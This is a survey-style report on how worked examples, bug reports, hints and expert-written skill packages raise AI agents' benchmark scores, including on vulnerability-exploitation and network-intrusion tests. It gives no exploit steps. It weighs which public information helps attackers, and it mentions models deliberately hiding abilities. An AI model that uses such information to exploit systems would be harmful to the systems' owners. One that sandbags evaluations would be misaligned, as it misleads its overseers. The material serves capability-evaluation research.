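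The 2026 experiments on newer reasoning models don't settle whether o1-preview's result still holds. Chung and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 but started at 16 examples, so their results can only show the effect of adding more. The evidence that examples add little to today's best models on familiar questions therefore comes mainly from o3 Mini, o1-preview, and the trend from weaker to stronger models. That trend is fairly consistent, but testing a current model with and without examples would be better evidence.

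### Unfamiliar rules, data and websites

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) uses a puzzle that no model could have memorised. The puzzle is based on a grid with a different fruit on each square. The model reads a list of the fruits on a random walk between neighbouring squares, from which it can work out the layout. It then has to name the fruit two squares to the right of a given fruit. A few pairs of fruits show which direction counts as right. Each demonstration is a complete solved puzzle with the fruits in different places, so the model can't copy the answer.

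Demonstrations improved performance in nine models from seven families. In the three Qwen3 models studied most closely, the gains levelled off as the number of demonstrations approached 32. Earlier researchers had found that closed models also failed this task without demonstrations.

Matsutani and colleagues also examined the smaller models' internal activity and could recover the grid's layout from it equally well with or without demonstrations. Erasing that information harmed the models' answers more when the prompt included demonstrations. The models had apparently worked out the layout in both cases but used it more after seeing solved puzzles. Shortcuts, such as ruling out fruits, also contributed to the gain. A zero-shot score on this task can therefore miss something a model has already worked out. Researchers also study this possibility by deliberately hiding abilities in models.

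The same approach helped on more practical tasks, including choosing the next action on a website that didn't appear in the examples. This is relevant to agents, though the test scored individual steps and not whether the agent finished the job. Scores also rose on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from coloured grids. That result needs more caution, because the models rarely solved a whole puzzle and the researchers gave credit for each correct cell. Copying the input grid unchanged would earn 51% on the first version and 57% on the second.

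Laboratory data can be just as unfamiliar. *CME-SpectrumBench* (Wong, Tennyson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can extract physical quantities from simulated measurements of materials. Almost all of its 190 questions come with three solved examples, from which the model has to work out a method of analysis. A score of 0.5 out of 1 means an error about as large as the usual experimental error. The best model scored 0.34 when it read the numbers directly. Access to a Python interpreter raised the best score to 0.46, about the same as the score of a graduate student's code.

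In some runs, Wong and colleagues told the model to try its program on the solved examples and compare the results with the known answers. The examples then also served as test cases, which could be especially useful to an agent because it can find and fix its own mistakes. But the team didn't run the questions without examples, so the scores don't show how much the examples helped. In early trials, models sometimes copied an answer from an example, so the team made sure that the right answers to the examples and the test questions never overlapped.

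Even on a single task, the effect of adding examples varies between models. When Chung and colleagues increased the number of examples from 16 to 128, GPT-5.2's score rose from 80.5% to 85.7% on questions about detective novels but stayed at about 76% on geometry. Qwen3-14B's score rose from 66.2% to 73.1% on geometry and fell from 76.0% to 72.7% on the novels.

### Which examples, and in what order

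A user with a large collection of solved problems might search it for those most like the new one. Chung and colleagues compared the most similar examples with the least similar ones and with a set that they hadn't matched to the question. The most similar examples worked best for sorting bank messages, since messages with similar wording usually belong in the same category. On maths and detective novels, the most similar examples did worse than the alternatives. Two geometry problems can look alike but need different methods, and the model may follow the wrong method.

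Choosing examples by their measured effect works better. Wan and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro many random subsets of a collection of examples and used a statistical model of its accuracy to estimate how much each example contributed. On a task about recognising geometric shapes, about ten of the best examples worked at least as well as thirty of the worst. On another task, fewer than twenty good examples were almost as useful as all 42. Comparing the best with the worst exaggerates the gain over choosing at random, but the selected sets also reached their top scores with far fewer examples than random sets did.

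Searching for the best worked examples to put in a prompt requires questions with known answers and many runs of the model. An evaluator usually has both, but a person attempting something new may not be able to tell a good result from a bad one, and so can't search in this way. An evaluator who uses examples chosen by search may therefore overstate what that person could achieve, though someone with an expert's help might get good examples without searching.

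Chung and colleagues found that models often did better with their own solutions as examples than with the dataset's, even when their own were wrong. With 16 geometry examples, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 23.6% using the dataset's solutions and 35.6% using its own incorrect ones. The advantage shrank in stronger models. The textbook solutions that an ordinary user is most likely to have may therefore be among the less effective examples, at least for weak models.

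The order of examples can matter more than their number. Chung and colleagues arranged the same 16 geometry examples so that the content changed either gradually or abruptly. GPT-5.2 scored 80.4% with the gradual order and 72.7% with the abrupt one. This changed its score more than going from 16 examples to 128 did on any of the three tasks. With 128 examples, the difference between the two orders fell below one point. An evaluator who tries only one order of a few examples could easily conclude that examples don't help when the problem is the order.

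### Why hundreds of examples can lower a score

*AdapShot* (Ou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B's score on QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, rose and then fell as examples were added. It scored 20% with no examples, 54% with eight, 78% with 256, 77% with 512 and 67% with 1,024. Guessing between the two possible answers would give about 50%, so a score of 20% suggests that the model often replied in a form that the marking didn't accept. The first eight examples may have done little more than fix that. The rise from 54% to 78% is better evidence that the model learned the task.

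The later fall has several possible causes, one of which is the length of the prompt. In *CL-bench* (2026), which tests whether models can learn from material in the prompt, most models solved about 25–35% of tasks with up to 4,000 tokens of material but only 5–10% with more than 32,000. GPT-5.1 did best with the longer material, solving 16.2% of tasks. Longer material also contains more to learn, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, conclude that models learn well from a few examples but not from many, and attribute this to the difficulty of combining information across a long prompt.

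The quality of the added examples also matters. A collection contains a limited number of very useful examples, and once the prompt includes those, further additions may be irrelevant or demonstrate a conflicting method. Adding examples also increases the number of bad orderings possible. When Chung and colleagues tested random orders, scores on reasoning tasks varied more as the number of examples grew.

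A model that scores no better with 1,000 examples than with none may do much better with 200. An evaluator therefore can't establish the most a model would gain from examples just by putting every available one in the prompt.

### When a zero-shot score is a fair estimate

When a reasoning model takes a multiple-choice or short-answer test in a well-documented subject, its zero-shot score is probably a fair estimate of what users with solved examples would get, provided the model has enough room to reason and the marking accepts right answers in unexpected forms. Under those conditions, adding a few examples by default could lower the score and make it less accurate.

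Question sets about laboratory troubleshooting are a less certain case. Their form is familiar, but some answers may depend on practical knowledge that people rarely write down, and good examples could supply that knowledge. The medical and science benchmarks above don't test this possibility.

A zero-shot score is a poor estimate of what a model can do when the task requires it to infer a rule from unfamiliar data, produce an unusual kind of output, or act in an environment where it could learn from someone else's successful attempt. Many biology design tasks and agent tests are like this, so leaving out examples matters most in some of the newer and more realistic tests. Zero-shot scores are also unreliable for base models and for small or old models, which can still gain a lot from examples.

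AISI uses separate validation questions to choose the best prompt for each model. This approach suits these mixed results because it keeps examples only where they help. It works less well if the only examples tested are a few textbook solutions in one fixed order, since it might drop them for a model that would benefit from better ones.

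## Documents and hints in cybersecurity tests

The clearest measurements of how much documents help a model come from cybersecurity. Several tests keep the task, model and harness the same and change only the information the agent gets, so the difference in scores comes almost entirely from that information. The gains are mostly larger than those from worked examples on familiar questions, because a bug report or patch contains facts about a specific flaw that the model would otherwise have to discover.

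### CyberGym's four levels

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 flaws that developers had already found and fixed in 188 open-source projects. All are errors in how a program handles memory. The agent must write an input file that makes the flawed program crash. A scoring program runs the file on the flawed and repaired versions, and the agent succeeds if only the flawed one crashes. Such a crash proves that the flaw is real, but taking control of someone's computer would require much more.

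The test has four levels, each providing more information than the one before. The table shows the success rate of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, at each level.

| Level | What the agent gets | Situation it imitates | GPT-4.1's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The program's source code | Nobody has reported the flaw | 3.5% |
| 1 | Also a short description of the flaw | A public report exists, without a working demonstration | 9.4% |
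| 2 | Also a record of a crash, showing where in the code it happened | The report includes the flaw's exact location | 13.1% |
| 3 | Also the patch and the repaired code | A fix is public, but many users haven't installed it | 17.1% |

Supplying all the material raised GPT-4.1's score by 13.6 points, a normalized gain of about 14%. The description, typically only 24 words long, accounts for 5.9 of those points. Even with the patch, the agent failed on more than four-fifths of the flaws. Because each level includes everything below it, the results don't show how much the patch would help someone who has no crash record.

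If a model had memorised the published reports during training, it would do too well at Level 0, and the documents would look less useful than they are. Wang and colleagues checked this with 142 flaws that became public after GPT-4.1's training data ended. The agent solved five of them from the code alone, also 3.5%. Five successes allow only a rough comparison, but it gives no sign that memorisation inflated the baseline.

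Other changes raised scores as much as the documents did. On a sample of 300 tasks at Level 1, GPT-5 solved 7.7% with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning, a rise of 14.3 points, which is slightly more than GPT-4.1 gained from all the added material. Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 in four harnesses at Level 1. The best harness solved 9.4% of the tasks, but together the four solved 18.4%, more than a single harness solved with the patch. A low score without documents may therefore reflect too little reasoning or too few attempts as much as missing information.

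### What newer models score, and at which level

Scores have risen quickly since then. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 51%, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 67% and Claude Mythos Preview reached 83%, according to a reference page on *CyberGym*. depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* reports that by August 2026 several companies were claiming more than 90%.

Nearly all of these scores are from Level 1. Wang and colleagues rank agents at that level on their public leaderboard, and depthfirst, a security company, notes that the industry still mostly publishes Level 1 results. At this level the agent is given a short description of the flaw, so the standard CyberGym score measures how well a model reproduces a flaw that someone else has found.

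A model that scores 90% with the description can gain at most 10 points from the crash record and the patch, so testing at Levels 2 and 3 now adds little information. Comparing Level 1 with Level 0 is more useful. GPT-4.1's Level 0 score was a little over a third of its Level 1 score, but there is no reason to expect the same ratio for a model ten times as successful. Wang and colleagues found that code-only ability was rising in 2025. When they had agents search the latest versions of 431 open-source projects without any description, GPT-4.1 found 7 previously unknown flaws and GPT-5 found 22.

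Internet access also affects what a level measures. The reports and fixes for CyberGym's flaws are public, so an agent that could search the web might find the patch and turn a Level 1 test into something like Level 3. The version of *CyberGym* in Inspect Evals, a collection of tests that the UK government hosts, runs the agent without internet access. This keeps the levels separate, but it also stops the agent from installing extra tools, which the original setup allowed. Two CyberGym scores at the same level can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the model.

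depthfirst argues that Level 1 is now saturated and recommends newer tests, including CyberGym-E2E, a successor from the same research group. It has 920 tasks in which the agent must discover a flaw, demonstrate it and repair it. The company has built a similar test of its own, so it has some interest in the change, but scores above 90% support its argument.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench. Every model tested there gets the patch, so the score doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra could have done as well without it.

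### Errors in CyberGym's materials

The differences between levels are misleading unless a task's description, crash record and patch all concern the same flaw. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, checked all 1,507 tasks in November 2026 and found inconsistencies in 338 (22.4%).

In 205 of those tasks, the supposedly repaired version still contains a flaw that fits the description. An agent can do what the description asks and still fail, because its file crashes both versions. In another 110 tasks, the description and the patch agree but concern a different flaw from the one in the crash record. The other 23 have a misleading description or an unrelated patch.

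Ding and Wu also examined a Level 1 run by GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. It solved 85.3% of the tasks by CyberGym's usual rule, but only 78.8% if its file also had to trigger the flaw in the crash record. It passed 90.0% of the tasks with consistent materials, and 3.7% of those passes triggered a different flaw. It passed 63.6% of the tasks whose description and patch pointed to the wrong flaw, and 40% of those passes triggered a different flaw. The mismatched tasks may also be harder in other ways, so the wrong description may not explain the whole difference.

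These errors make the levels harder to compare. An agent given a wrong description at Level 1 has nothing to check it against. At Level 2, it also gets a crash record of the intended flaw and may notice the conflict. Some of GPT-4.1's 3.7-point improvement from Level 1 to Level 2 could therefore come from correcting bad information rather than from knowing where the flaw is. At Level 3, the patch is wrong in 119 tasks, so GPT-4.1's score may understate how much a correct patch would help.

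The audit's figures are approximate. An AI model labelled the tasks twice, and human experts settled the 107 cases in which its labels differed. When reviewers checked 90 of the remaining tasks without seeing the labels, they changed two of the labels. No one has independently validated the verdicts on which flaw each of GLM-5.3's files triggered. But even if the true share of faulty tasks were half the audit's estimate, it would still matter, because the levels are only four to six points apart.

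### Hints for web applications and networks

CyberGym tests one step of an attack, on one program at a time. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) applies CyberGym's system of levels to a more realistic setting. It includes 110 flaws in 15 web applications, and eight simulated company networks with 156 machines in total. On the web tasks, the agent has to find and exploit the flaws from outside. On the network tasks, it starts from an entry point and has to take control of as many machines as it can.

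With no hints, the agent gets only an address to start from. In the web tasks, the agent also learns which pages contain flaws at the next level, and the type of each flaw at the highest level. In the network tasks, the first level of hints provides a map of the network, and the next adds a list of specific weaknesses and other hints, such as where someone has left login details.

GPT-5.5, the strongest of the six models tested, solved 16.1% of the web tasks without hints and 33.0% with them. On the networks, it went from 31.7% to 46.3%. The normalized gains are

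$$\frac{33.0-16.1}{100-16.1}\approx 20\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{46.3-31.7}{100-31.7}\approx 21\%.$$

In both settings, the hints removed about a fifth of the failures, even though the model's score without hints was twice as high on the networks.

Some hints helped more than others. Telling the agents which pages had flaws raised success by as much as 21.8 points, while also telling them the type of flaw brought smaller and less consistent gains. Liu and colleagues found that agents mostly failed because they never reached the right page. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws that were two steps from the starting page but only 11% of those six steps away. On the networks, the map did little for several agents, which still had to work out where the weaknesses were and how to combine them. The list of specific weaknesses had a clearer benefit.

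Three attempts without this information may give most of the benefit of a single attempt with it. The scores above are averages over three attempts. If a task counts as solved when any of the three succeeds, GPT-5.5 reached 28.2% on the web tasks and 43.9% on the networks without hints. Combining hints with three attempts could raise the scores further.

The network tasks also show that an agent can have access to useful documents and not use them. In one task that no system solved without hints, agents gained access to a company wiki that held what they needed for the next step, but they didn't search it systematically and missed the rest of the route. Pasting the relevant page into the prompt would have removed that obstacle and raised the agent's score, even though the information was already available to the agent.

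### Weakness categories and bug reports

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents on 40 flaws for which organisations had paid rewards to the people who reported them. The agents worked at four levels of information: nothing about the flaw, its general category of weakness, the category and the title of the original bug report, or the whole report. Each agent had up to three attempts at each task.

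The agents succeeded on 0% to 12.5% of the tasks without information, and on 32.5% to 67.5% with the full report. The information also changed which agents did best. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running the o3 model, ranked first without information, at 12.5%, but fourth with the report, at 47.5%. GPT-4.1, in a harness that the researchers built, rose from 0% to 55%. A test without documents can therefore rank models in the wrong order for users who have documents. This matters if a developer decides how much further testing to do by comparing a new model with an older one.

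However, giving the agent the full report changes more than the information it has about the flaw. At the other levels, the agent can succeed by finding any flaw that the researchers have recorded for that system. With the full report, it has to use one particular flaw, but it also gets any other details it needs, such as a user's login, and a program that checks for success. The agent can learn from this program what counts as success, so some of the gain may come from having a clearer goal.

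The weakness category allows a cleaner comparison because the task stays the same. Zhang and colleagues added up the rewards for the flaws that eight agents found, and the total rose from $9,700 without the category to $18,705 with it. Several agents found the same flaws, and when each flaw is counted once, the total rises from $5,825 to $8,830. Two of the eight agents earned less with the category. A few large rewards can dominate these totals, so the totals are only a rough measure of how many more flaws the agents found.

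Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues found in *CVE-Bench* (2025) that a description can also make an agent do worse. They tested agents running GPT-4o on 40 critical flaws in web applications, with and without the description from the US government's public database. The best result was still higher with a description, at 25% of the tasks compared with 13% without one. These two results may come from different agents, so the 12-point difference isn't strictly the gain from having a description. The paper's introduction gives 13% as the best result with a description, but its results section and conclusion give 25%.

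AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, did better without the description of the flaw when it had five attempts. When left to explore, it sometimes found easier flaws than the one described, according to its logs. These earned full credit because CVE-Bench counts any of eight kinds of successful attack, whichever flaw the agent uses. The description was accurate, but it directed the agent to a harder problem. It could do the same to an attacker who only wants to get in.

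By June 2026, GPT-5.5 was solving 93.1% of CVE-Bench tasks in a single attempt, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko. If the model was given a description of each vulnerability in those runs, its score without one could be much lower.

Researchers have tested agents with and without a public description of the flaw since at least 2024, when Fang, Bindu and colleagues published *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 known flaws (87%) with the description and one (7%) without it. This 80-point gain is far larger than any later measured with CyberGym or CVE-Bench. With only 15 flaws, the choice of tasks could easily account for much of the difference, so it would be unwise to expect the same gain elsewhere.

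The 2024 study also shows that a description helps only a model that can act on it. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) note in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* that all eight open models in the study failed on every flaw. The opposite happened with worked examples in maths, because a bug report is written for readers who already know how to use it. Such a report should most help mid-level models, which have the skill to use it but can't find the flaw without it. Very strong models should again gain little on any flaw they can find unaided.

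### Write-ups of solved challenges

After a capture-the-flag contest, participants often publish write-ups that explain how they solved each challenge. A write-up is much more informative than a bug report because it contains the solution. Its effect on a test depends on whether it covers the challenge in the test or a different one.

In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave agents write-ups, which are solutions written for people. The number of challenges solved rose by 29%, from 168 to 217. The purpose was to collect successful attempts for training other models, so it made sense to give the agents all the help available. As a measure of ability, the higher figure is inflated by leakage from the write-ups. The increase was still fairly modest, which suggests that following a write-up takes some skill, since the agent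 has to fill in missing steps and adapt them to its own setup.

Write-ups of other challenges are closer to worked examples. An agent can search a library of them for a similar problem and borrow the approach, as a human contestant might. CRAKEN, an agent that Shao and colleagues built in 2025, does this. It solved 22% of the 200 contest problems in NYU CTF Bench, about three percentage points more than earlier agents. Other differences between the agents could also have affected their scores, so the gap is only a rough estimate of the library's contribution. Running the same agent with the library and with an empty one would give a better estimate, provided any write-ups of the test challenges were removed first. Replacing the relevant write-ups with random ones would then show whether the agent benefits from their content or just from the extra step of looking something up.

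An effect of only a few points would fit the results for worked examples, since contest write-ups have been public for years and models have probably been trained on many of them.

### Which information an attacker would have

The main objection to all these results is that hints make the task easier, so a higher score isn't evidence of any ability that the plain test missed. García-Carrasco and colleagues used only Level 1 of CyberGym for a related reason. They think Levels 2 and 3 leak parts of the solution, and they consider Level 1 the most realistic of the four levels because it resembles the position of a developer who has the code and a bug report.

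That is a reasonable choice for a study of developers, but attackers routinely study published patches, as Wang and colleagues point out. The patch also doesn't contain the answer CyberGym requires, which is a file that triggers the flaw. GPT-4.1 failed 83% of the time even with the patch. Whether it is realistic to supply a piece of information therefore depends on the person the test is meant to represent, and the hints in these tests vary widely in who could have them.

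| Information | Where it appears | Who would have it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | CyberGym, BountyBench | Anyone, if the software is open source |
| Public description of a flaw | CyberGym Level 1, CVE-Bench | Anyone, once it is published |
| Patch | CyberGym Level 3, ExploitBench | Anyone, once the fix to an open-source project is out |
| Full bug report | BountyBench | The reporter and the developer, then anyone if they publish it |
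| Crash record | CyberGym Level 2 | Someone who has already triggered the flaw, or a reader of a detailed report |
| Category of weakness | BountyBench | Nobody in advance for an unknown flaw, but an attacker could guess |
| Vulnerable pages of a website | AgentCyberRange | The test's author, or a reader of a public report if the flaw is known |
| Map of a private network and its weaknesses | AgentCyberRange | The test's author, or an insider |

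The gains from descriptions and patches are the most relevant to real misuse, because an attacker can get both without special access. For GPT-4.1, all the Level 3 material together made success almost five times as likely as the code alone. The crash record in that material is less clearly relevant, because Wang and colleagues produced it by running a file that already triggers the flaw, and someone with that file has already solved the task. But they also cite a survey in which security professionals considered the exact location of the flaw necessary for a complete report, so some attackers would have much of the same information.

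The AgentCyberRange gains are harder to interpret. Of its 110 web flaws, 56 are publicly known, 18 had not been disclosed, and the researchers planted the other 36. Attackers could not look up the undisclosed or planted flaws, which make up almost half the total. The rise from 16.1% to 33.0% includes these flaws, so it probably overstates what public documents alone would add. It does show that the agents' main difficulty was finding the right page. An attacker without the hint might find it another way, for instance with more attempts or a better search tool.

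Some BountyBench runs give the agent the category of weakness, which falls between public and private information. An attacker looking for an unknown flaw doesn't know its category, but Zhang and colleagues note that there are fewer than 1,000 categories, so an agent could try them in turn. Their runs with the category cost about $3.30 per agent and task at 2025 prices, including up to three attempts. At that rate, trying every category on one system would cost roughly $3,300, and an attacker who started with the common ones might pay far less. An organised group could afford that, but the agent would also have to recognise when the category it had been given was wrong.

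García-Carrasco and colleagues' results suggest that more information eventually stops helping. They ran small models, able to fit on one graphics processor, on ten CyberGym tasks with the description. In almost every run they examined, including those that failed, the model identified the right part of the code and had a correct idea of what was wrong. Runs failed when the model couldn't turn that idea into a working file. A crash record showing the location would have added little to what those models had already worked out.

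The objection is right that, as with ExploitBench, a good score with the patch is little evidence that a model could find an unknown flaw. GPT-4.1's 3.5% was a large underestimate of what it could do for someone targeting a flaw that was already public, though not of its ability to find flaws from code alone. A developer worried about both kinds of attacker needs the score from code alone and the score with the patch. The Level 1 result that most companies publish provides neither, because it gives the model more information than an attacker looking for unknown flaws would have and less than one who has read the patch.

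## Written procedures for agents

A written procedure can help an agent with every task of the same kind, unlike a bug report, which helps with one flaw in one program. In the main benchmark for such procedures, those written by experts raised agents' scores by about 17 percentage points, slightly more than GPT-4.1 gained from all of CyberGym's documents. Procedures that agents wrote for themselves helped far less and were sometimes associated with lower scores. Agents also gained much less when they had to find a suitable procedure in a large public collection.

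### What a skill package contains

Every skill package is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md. The file starts with the package's name and a short description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The folder can also hold scripts, templates, reference documents and worked examples. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and agents in OpenAI's and Google's harnesses can now use it too.

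The harness first shows the agent only each package's name and description. If a package looks relevant, the agent opens its full instructions, and its other files as needed. This keeps the prompt short, but the agent can miss a useful package whose description is vague.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,014,000 of these packages in public repositories, marketplaces and partners' collections, up from about 37,000 in January 2026. The count excludes duplicates within each source but not between sources, so the number of distinct packages is lower. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one website alone listed more than 1.55 million by September. Most packages are small, and 60% of those that Li and colleagues could download were a single file. The average package scored 6.2 out of 12 on their quality scale, which covers completeness, clarity,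 specificity and examples.

### How much expert-written packages help

For SkillsBench, 142 contributors submitted 400 tasks, and Li and colleagues kept 87. Each task is a piece of professional work, such as comparing hedge funds' regulatory filings or building a pivot table in a spreadsheet, and 81 of the 87 would take a specialist at least an hour. A program checks the finished work, and the agent passes only if every check succeeds. Each of 18 combinations of model and harness attempted every task three times with packages and three times without, for 9,396 runs in total.

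The team also screened the packages for leakage. Each package had to cover a class of problems rather than a single instance. Automated checks looked for filenames, constants, commands and expected outputs that belonged to the test task, and a person then reviewed each submission. The task instructions never named the package to use.

The mean pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, a context gain of 16.6 points. The normalized gain averaged 25.5%, so the packages removed about a quarter of the failures. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points.

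Stronger models didn't consistently gain more or less than weaker ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the lowest score without packages and also gained the least. GLM 5.1 gained the most, going from 32.7% to 58.4% and overtaking Claude Opus 4.8, which went from 45.7% to 54.1% in the same harness. The bug reports in BountyBench changed the ranking in the same way.

| Field | Gain (points) | With packages | Without packages | Tasks |
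|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 70.8% | 42.0% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 47.4% | 23.3% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 48.4% | 29.5% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 39.6% | 23.9% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 33.3% | 19.1% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 53.0% | 40.5% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 49.2% | 37.6% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 55.4% | 45.7% | 8 |

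These tasks are all legitimate work, and none tests an ability to cause harm. The cybersecurity tasks include repairing known flaws and detecting intrusions. The gains therefore show how much a good procedure can help an agent with specialist work, but not how much it would help with a dangerous task.

The cybersecurity average depends especially heavily on two of its seven tasks, detecting intrusions and auditing software dependencies, which gained 81.5 and 59.3 points. Scores on the other five were slightly lower on average with packages than without.

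Li and colleagues think the gains are largest in fields whose procedures are rare in training data. Worked examples showed the same pattern. Without packages, no agent completed the task on hedge funds' filings. With a package that explained how to query the regulator's database and how the filings are laid out, the pass rate rose to 68.5%.

### Packages that agents write for themselves

An evaluator without expert-written packages might ask the model to write its own. Li and colleagues tested this with three of the 18 combinations. In the first session, an agent studied the task and used Anthropic's guide to write one or more packages. It had instructions not to solve the task. In a second session, a new agent attempted the task with only those packages.

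| Harness and model | No packages | Self-written | Expert-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents scored 18 to 25 points above the baseline with expert-written packages, but 8 to 12 points below it with packages they wrote themselves. An evaluator who lets the model write its own notes therefore does not reproduce what an expert user supplies, and could wrongly conclude that written procedures don't help.

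The drop below the baseline is harder to interpret than the gap between the two kinds of package. Li and colleagues examined twelve attempts from tasks with unusually large differences. In ten of them, all with Codex or Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned its package. An unopened package can't lower a score, so something else probably differed between these runs and the baseline runs. The harnesses also brought the expert-written packages to the agents' attention but apparently not the self-written ones, so the comparison partly measures whether the agent noticed its package.

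When agents did use their own packages, they sometimes relied on mistakes in them. For a task about a 3D scan, one agent wrote that the measurements were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. In the next session, the agent ran the script without questioning it and got a mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. The expert's package warned against that assumption. But the task may have been ambiguous, because the maintainers later changed the checking program to also accept the millimetre reading.

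The best result for a self-written package came from leakage. The first agent had worked in the same environment that the checking program later inspected, and it listed the exact parts of a web page that needed fixing. Evaluators who try notes that an agent wrote for itself need to screen them as carefully as notes from any other source.

Other studies also find that expert-written packages are better, but they don't agree that self-written ones do harm. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, cite an earlier version of SkillsBench, in which self-written packages lowered scores by only 1.3 points. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), which describes an agent system that creates and manages its own packages, reports that self-written packages worked better than none but worse than human-written ones.

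Bek, Bok and Sun (2026), in *Knowledge or Calculator?*, tested eight models on investment work, such as building portfolios and analysing company accounts. Expert-written packages raised the mean score by 16.2 points and self-written ones by 0.5. The agents had only 12 turns for each task, and those that wrote notes had to use some of their turns to do so. In a smaller follow-up that removed a limit on document length, self-written notes raised the score by 3.9 points, and scores with human-written documents were 6.6 points higher still.

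Bek and colleagues suggest that self-written packages could work better if agents tested and corrected them over many tasks. Anthropic's repeat run of its RNA design task was closer to this, because the model's notes on earlier attempts came with scores.

### Instructions and scripts

Expert packages also contain working programs, which may account for much of their benefit. To separate the effects of documents and programs, Bek and colleagues gave some agents only the documents and others only the programs. The mean score was 36.6 out of 100 with neither, 42.2 with the documents and 56.1 with the programs. With the full package it was 52.8, lower than with the programs alone.

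One reason is that agents used up turns finding and reading the documents. On stress tests, which estimate a portfolio's losses in a crisis, the score fell from 46.9 with tools to 28.1 with the full package. Agents also accessed the tools differently in the two conditions, so the turns spent on documents may not explain the whole drop. But an evaluator who supplies a package and sets a tight limit on turns could miss some of the package's benefit.

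Documents raised the agent's score for identifying a portfolio's risks from 2.3 to 38.2, far more than tools did. Much of that gain came from the marking, because the document listed the four labels that the marking program accepted, and agents without it often described risks in other words. After Bek and colleagues corrected the marking, the gain from the full package on this task fell from 37.6 to 7.9 points in the six models that ran without serious failures. As with the GSM8K examples, the material had helped more with the expected form of the answer than with finding it.

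SkillsBench may have a milder version of this problem. Li and colleagues found that the packages for some of the tasks that improved most specified file formats or other properties that the checking program tested. Real work has format requirements too, so this isn't necessarily leakage. But someone evaluating dangerous capabilities would want to know how much of a gain comes from such details, because an attacker doesn't have to satisfy a checking program.

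### An independent rerun

In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the same 87 tasks with three models in each of three harnesses. All nine combinations improved, by 4.6 to 19.5 points, averaging about 12.8.

GPT-5.5 in Codex gained 19.7 points in the original study and 11.9 in the rerun, even though Cheng and colleagues explicitly told the agents to use the packages. Different software versions or settings could explain the difference. The rerun confirms that the packages help, but one team's estimate of the gain may be off by several points.

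On 32 of the 87 tasks, the same packages helped some combinations and hurt others. Some of these reversals are probably chance, because with three runs per condition, one lucky run changes a task's pass rate by 33 percentage points. Chance is a less likely explanation for the results of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Codex on an exam-scheduling task, which it passed in all three runs without packages and ran out of time on in all three with them. The packages favoured a demanding optimisation method, which the agent struggled to get working. GPT-5.5 passed every time with the same packages in the same harness, and in one run it switched to a simpler method when the first one failed.

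### Harnesses, losses and length

The harness can change how much a model gains from packages, even if it barely changes the model's score without them. In SkillsBench, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.1% without packages in OpenHands, an open-source harness, and 43.0% in Anthropic's Claude Code. With packages, it scored 53.1% in OpenHands and 61.2% in Claude Code. Testing Claude only without packages would have shown almost no difference between the two harnesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro also gained more from packages in its developer's own harness.

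Packages lowered the average score on 13 of the 87 tasks, by at most 7.4 points. Li and colleagues found that some of these packages recommended a heavier method than the task needed, and others steered the agent away from a better approach of its own or towards software it couldn't debug. Experts may not notice such problems when they write a procedure, because they can tell when to ignore it.

Short packages seem to work better than exhaustive ones. Tasks gained 19.0 points with the shortest instructions, 21.5 with medium-length ones, 14.5 with long ones and only 0.7 with the longest, although just five tasks were in that last group. Tasks with one to three packages gained 18 to 19 points, while those with four or more gained 10.1.

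These figures compare different tasks, so length and number may not be the cause. Cheng and colleagues provide some evidence that agents can use many packages if someone explains how they fit together. For the 41 tasks with at least three packages, they added a plan that set out when to use each package and which files to pass from one step to the next. The plan raised pass rates by 6.5 to 11.4 points compared with the same packages alone, and by 21 to 27 points on the 11 tasks with five or six packages. An expert could easily write such a plan, so even the SkillsBench scores may be below what a well-organised user would get.

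### Finding a package in a large collection

SkillsBench places the right packages in the agent's environment. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) used 84 of the SkillsBench tasks but made agents search for the right packages among 34,198 public ones.

| Packages available to the agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |
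| SkillsBench packages, ready to open | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Public collection, with the SkillsBench packages added | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Public collection only | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |

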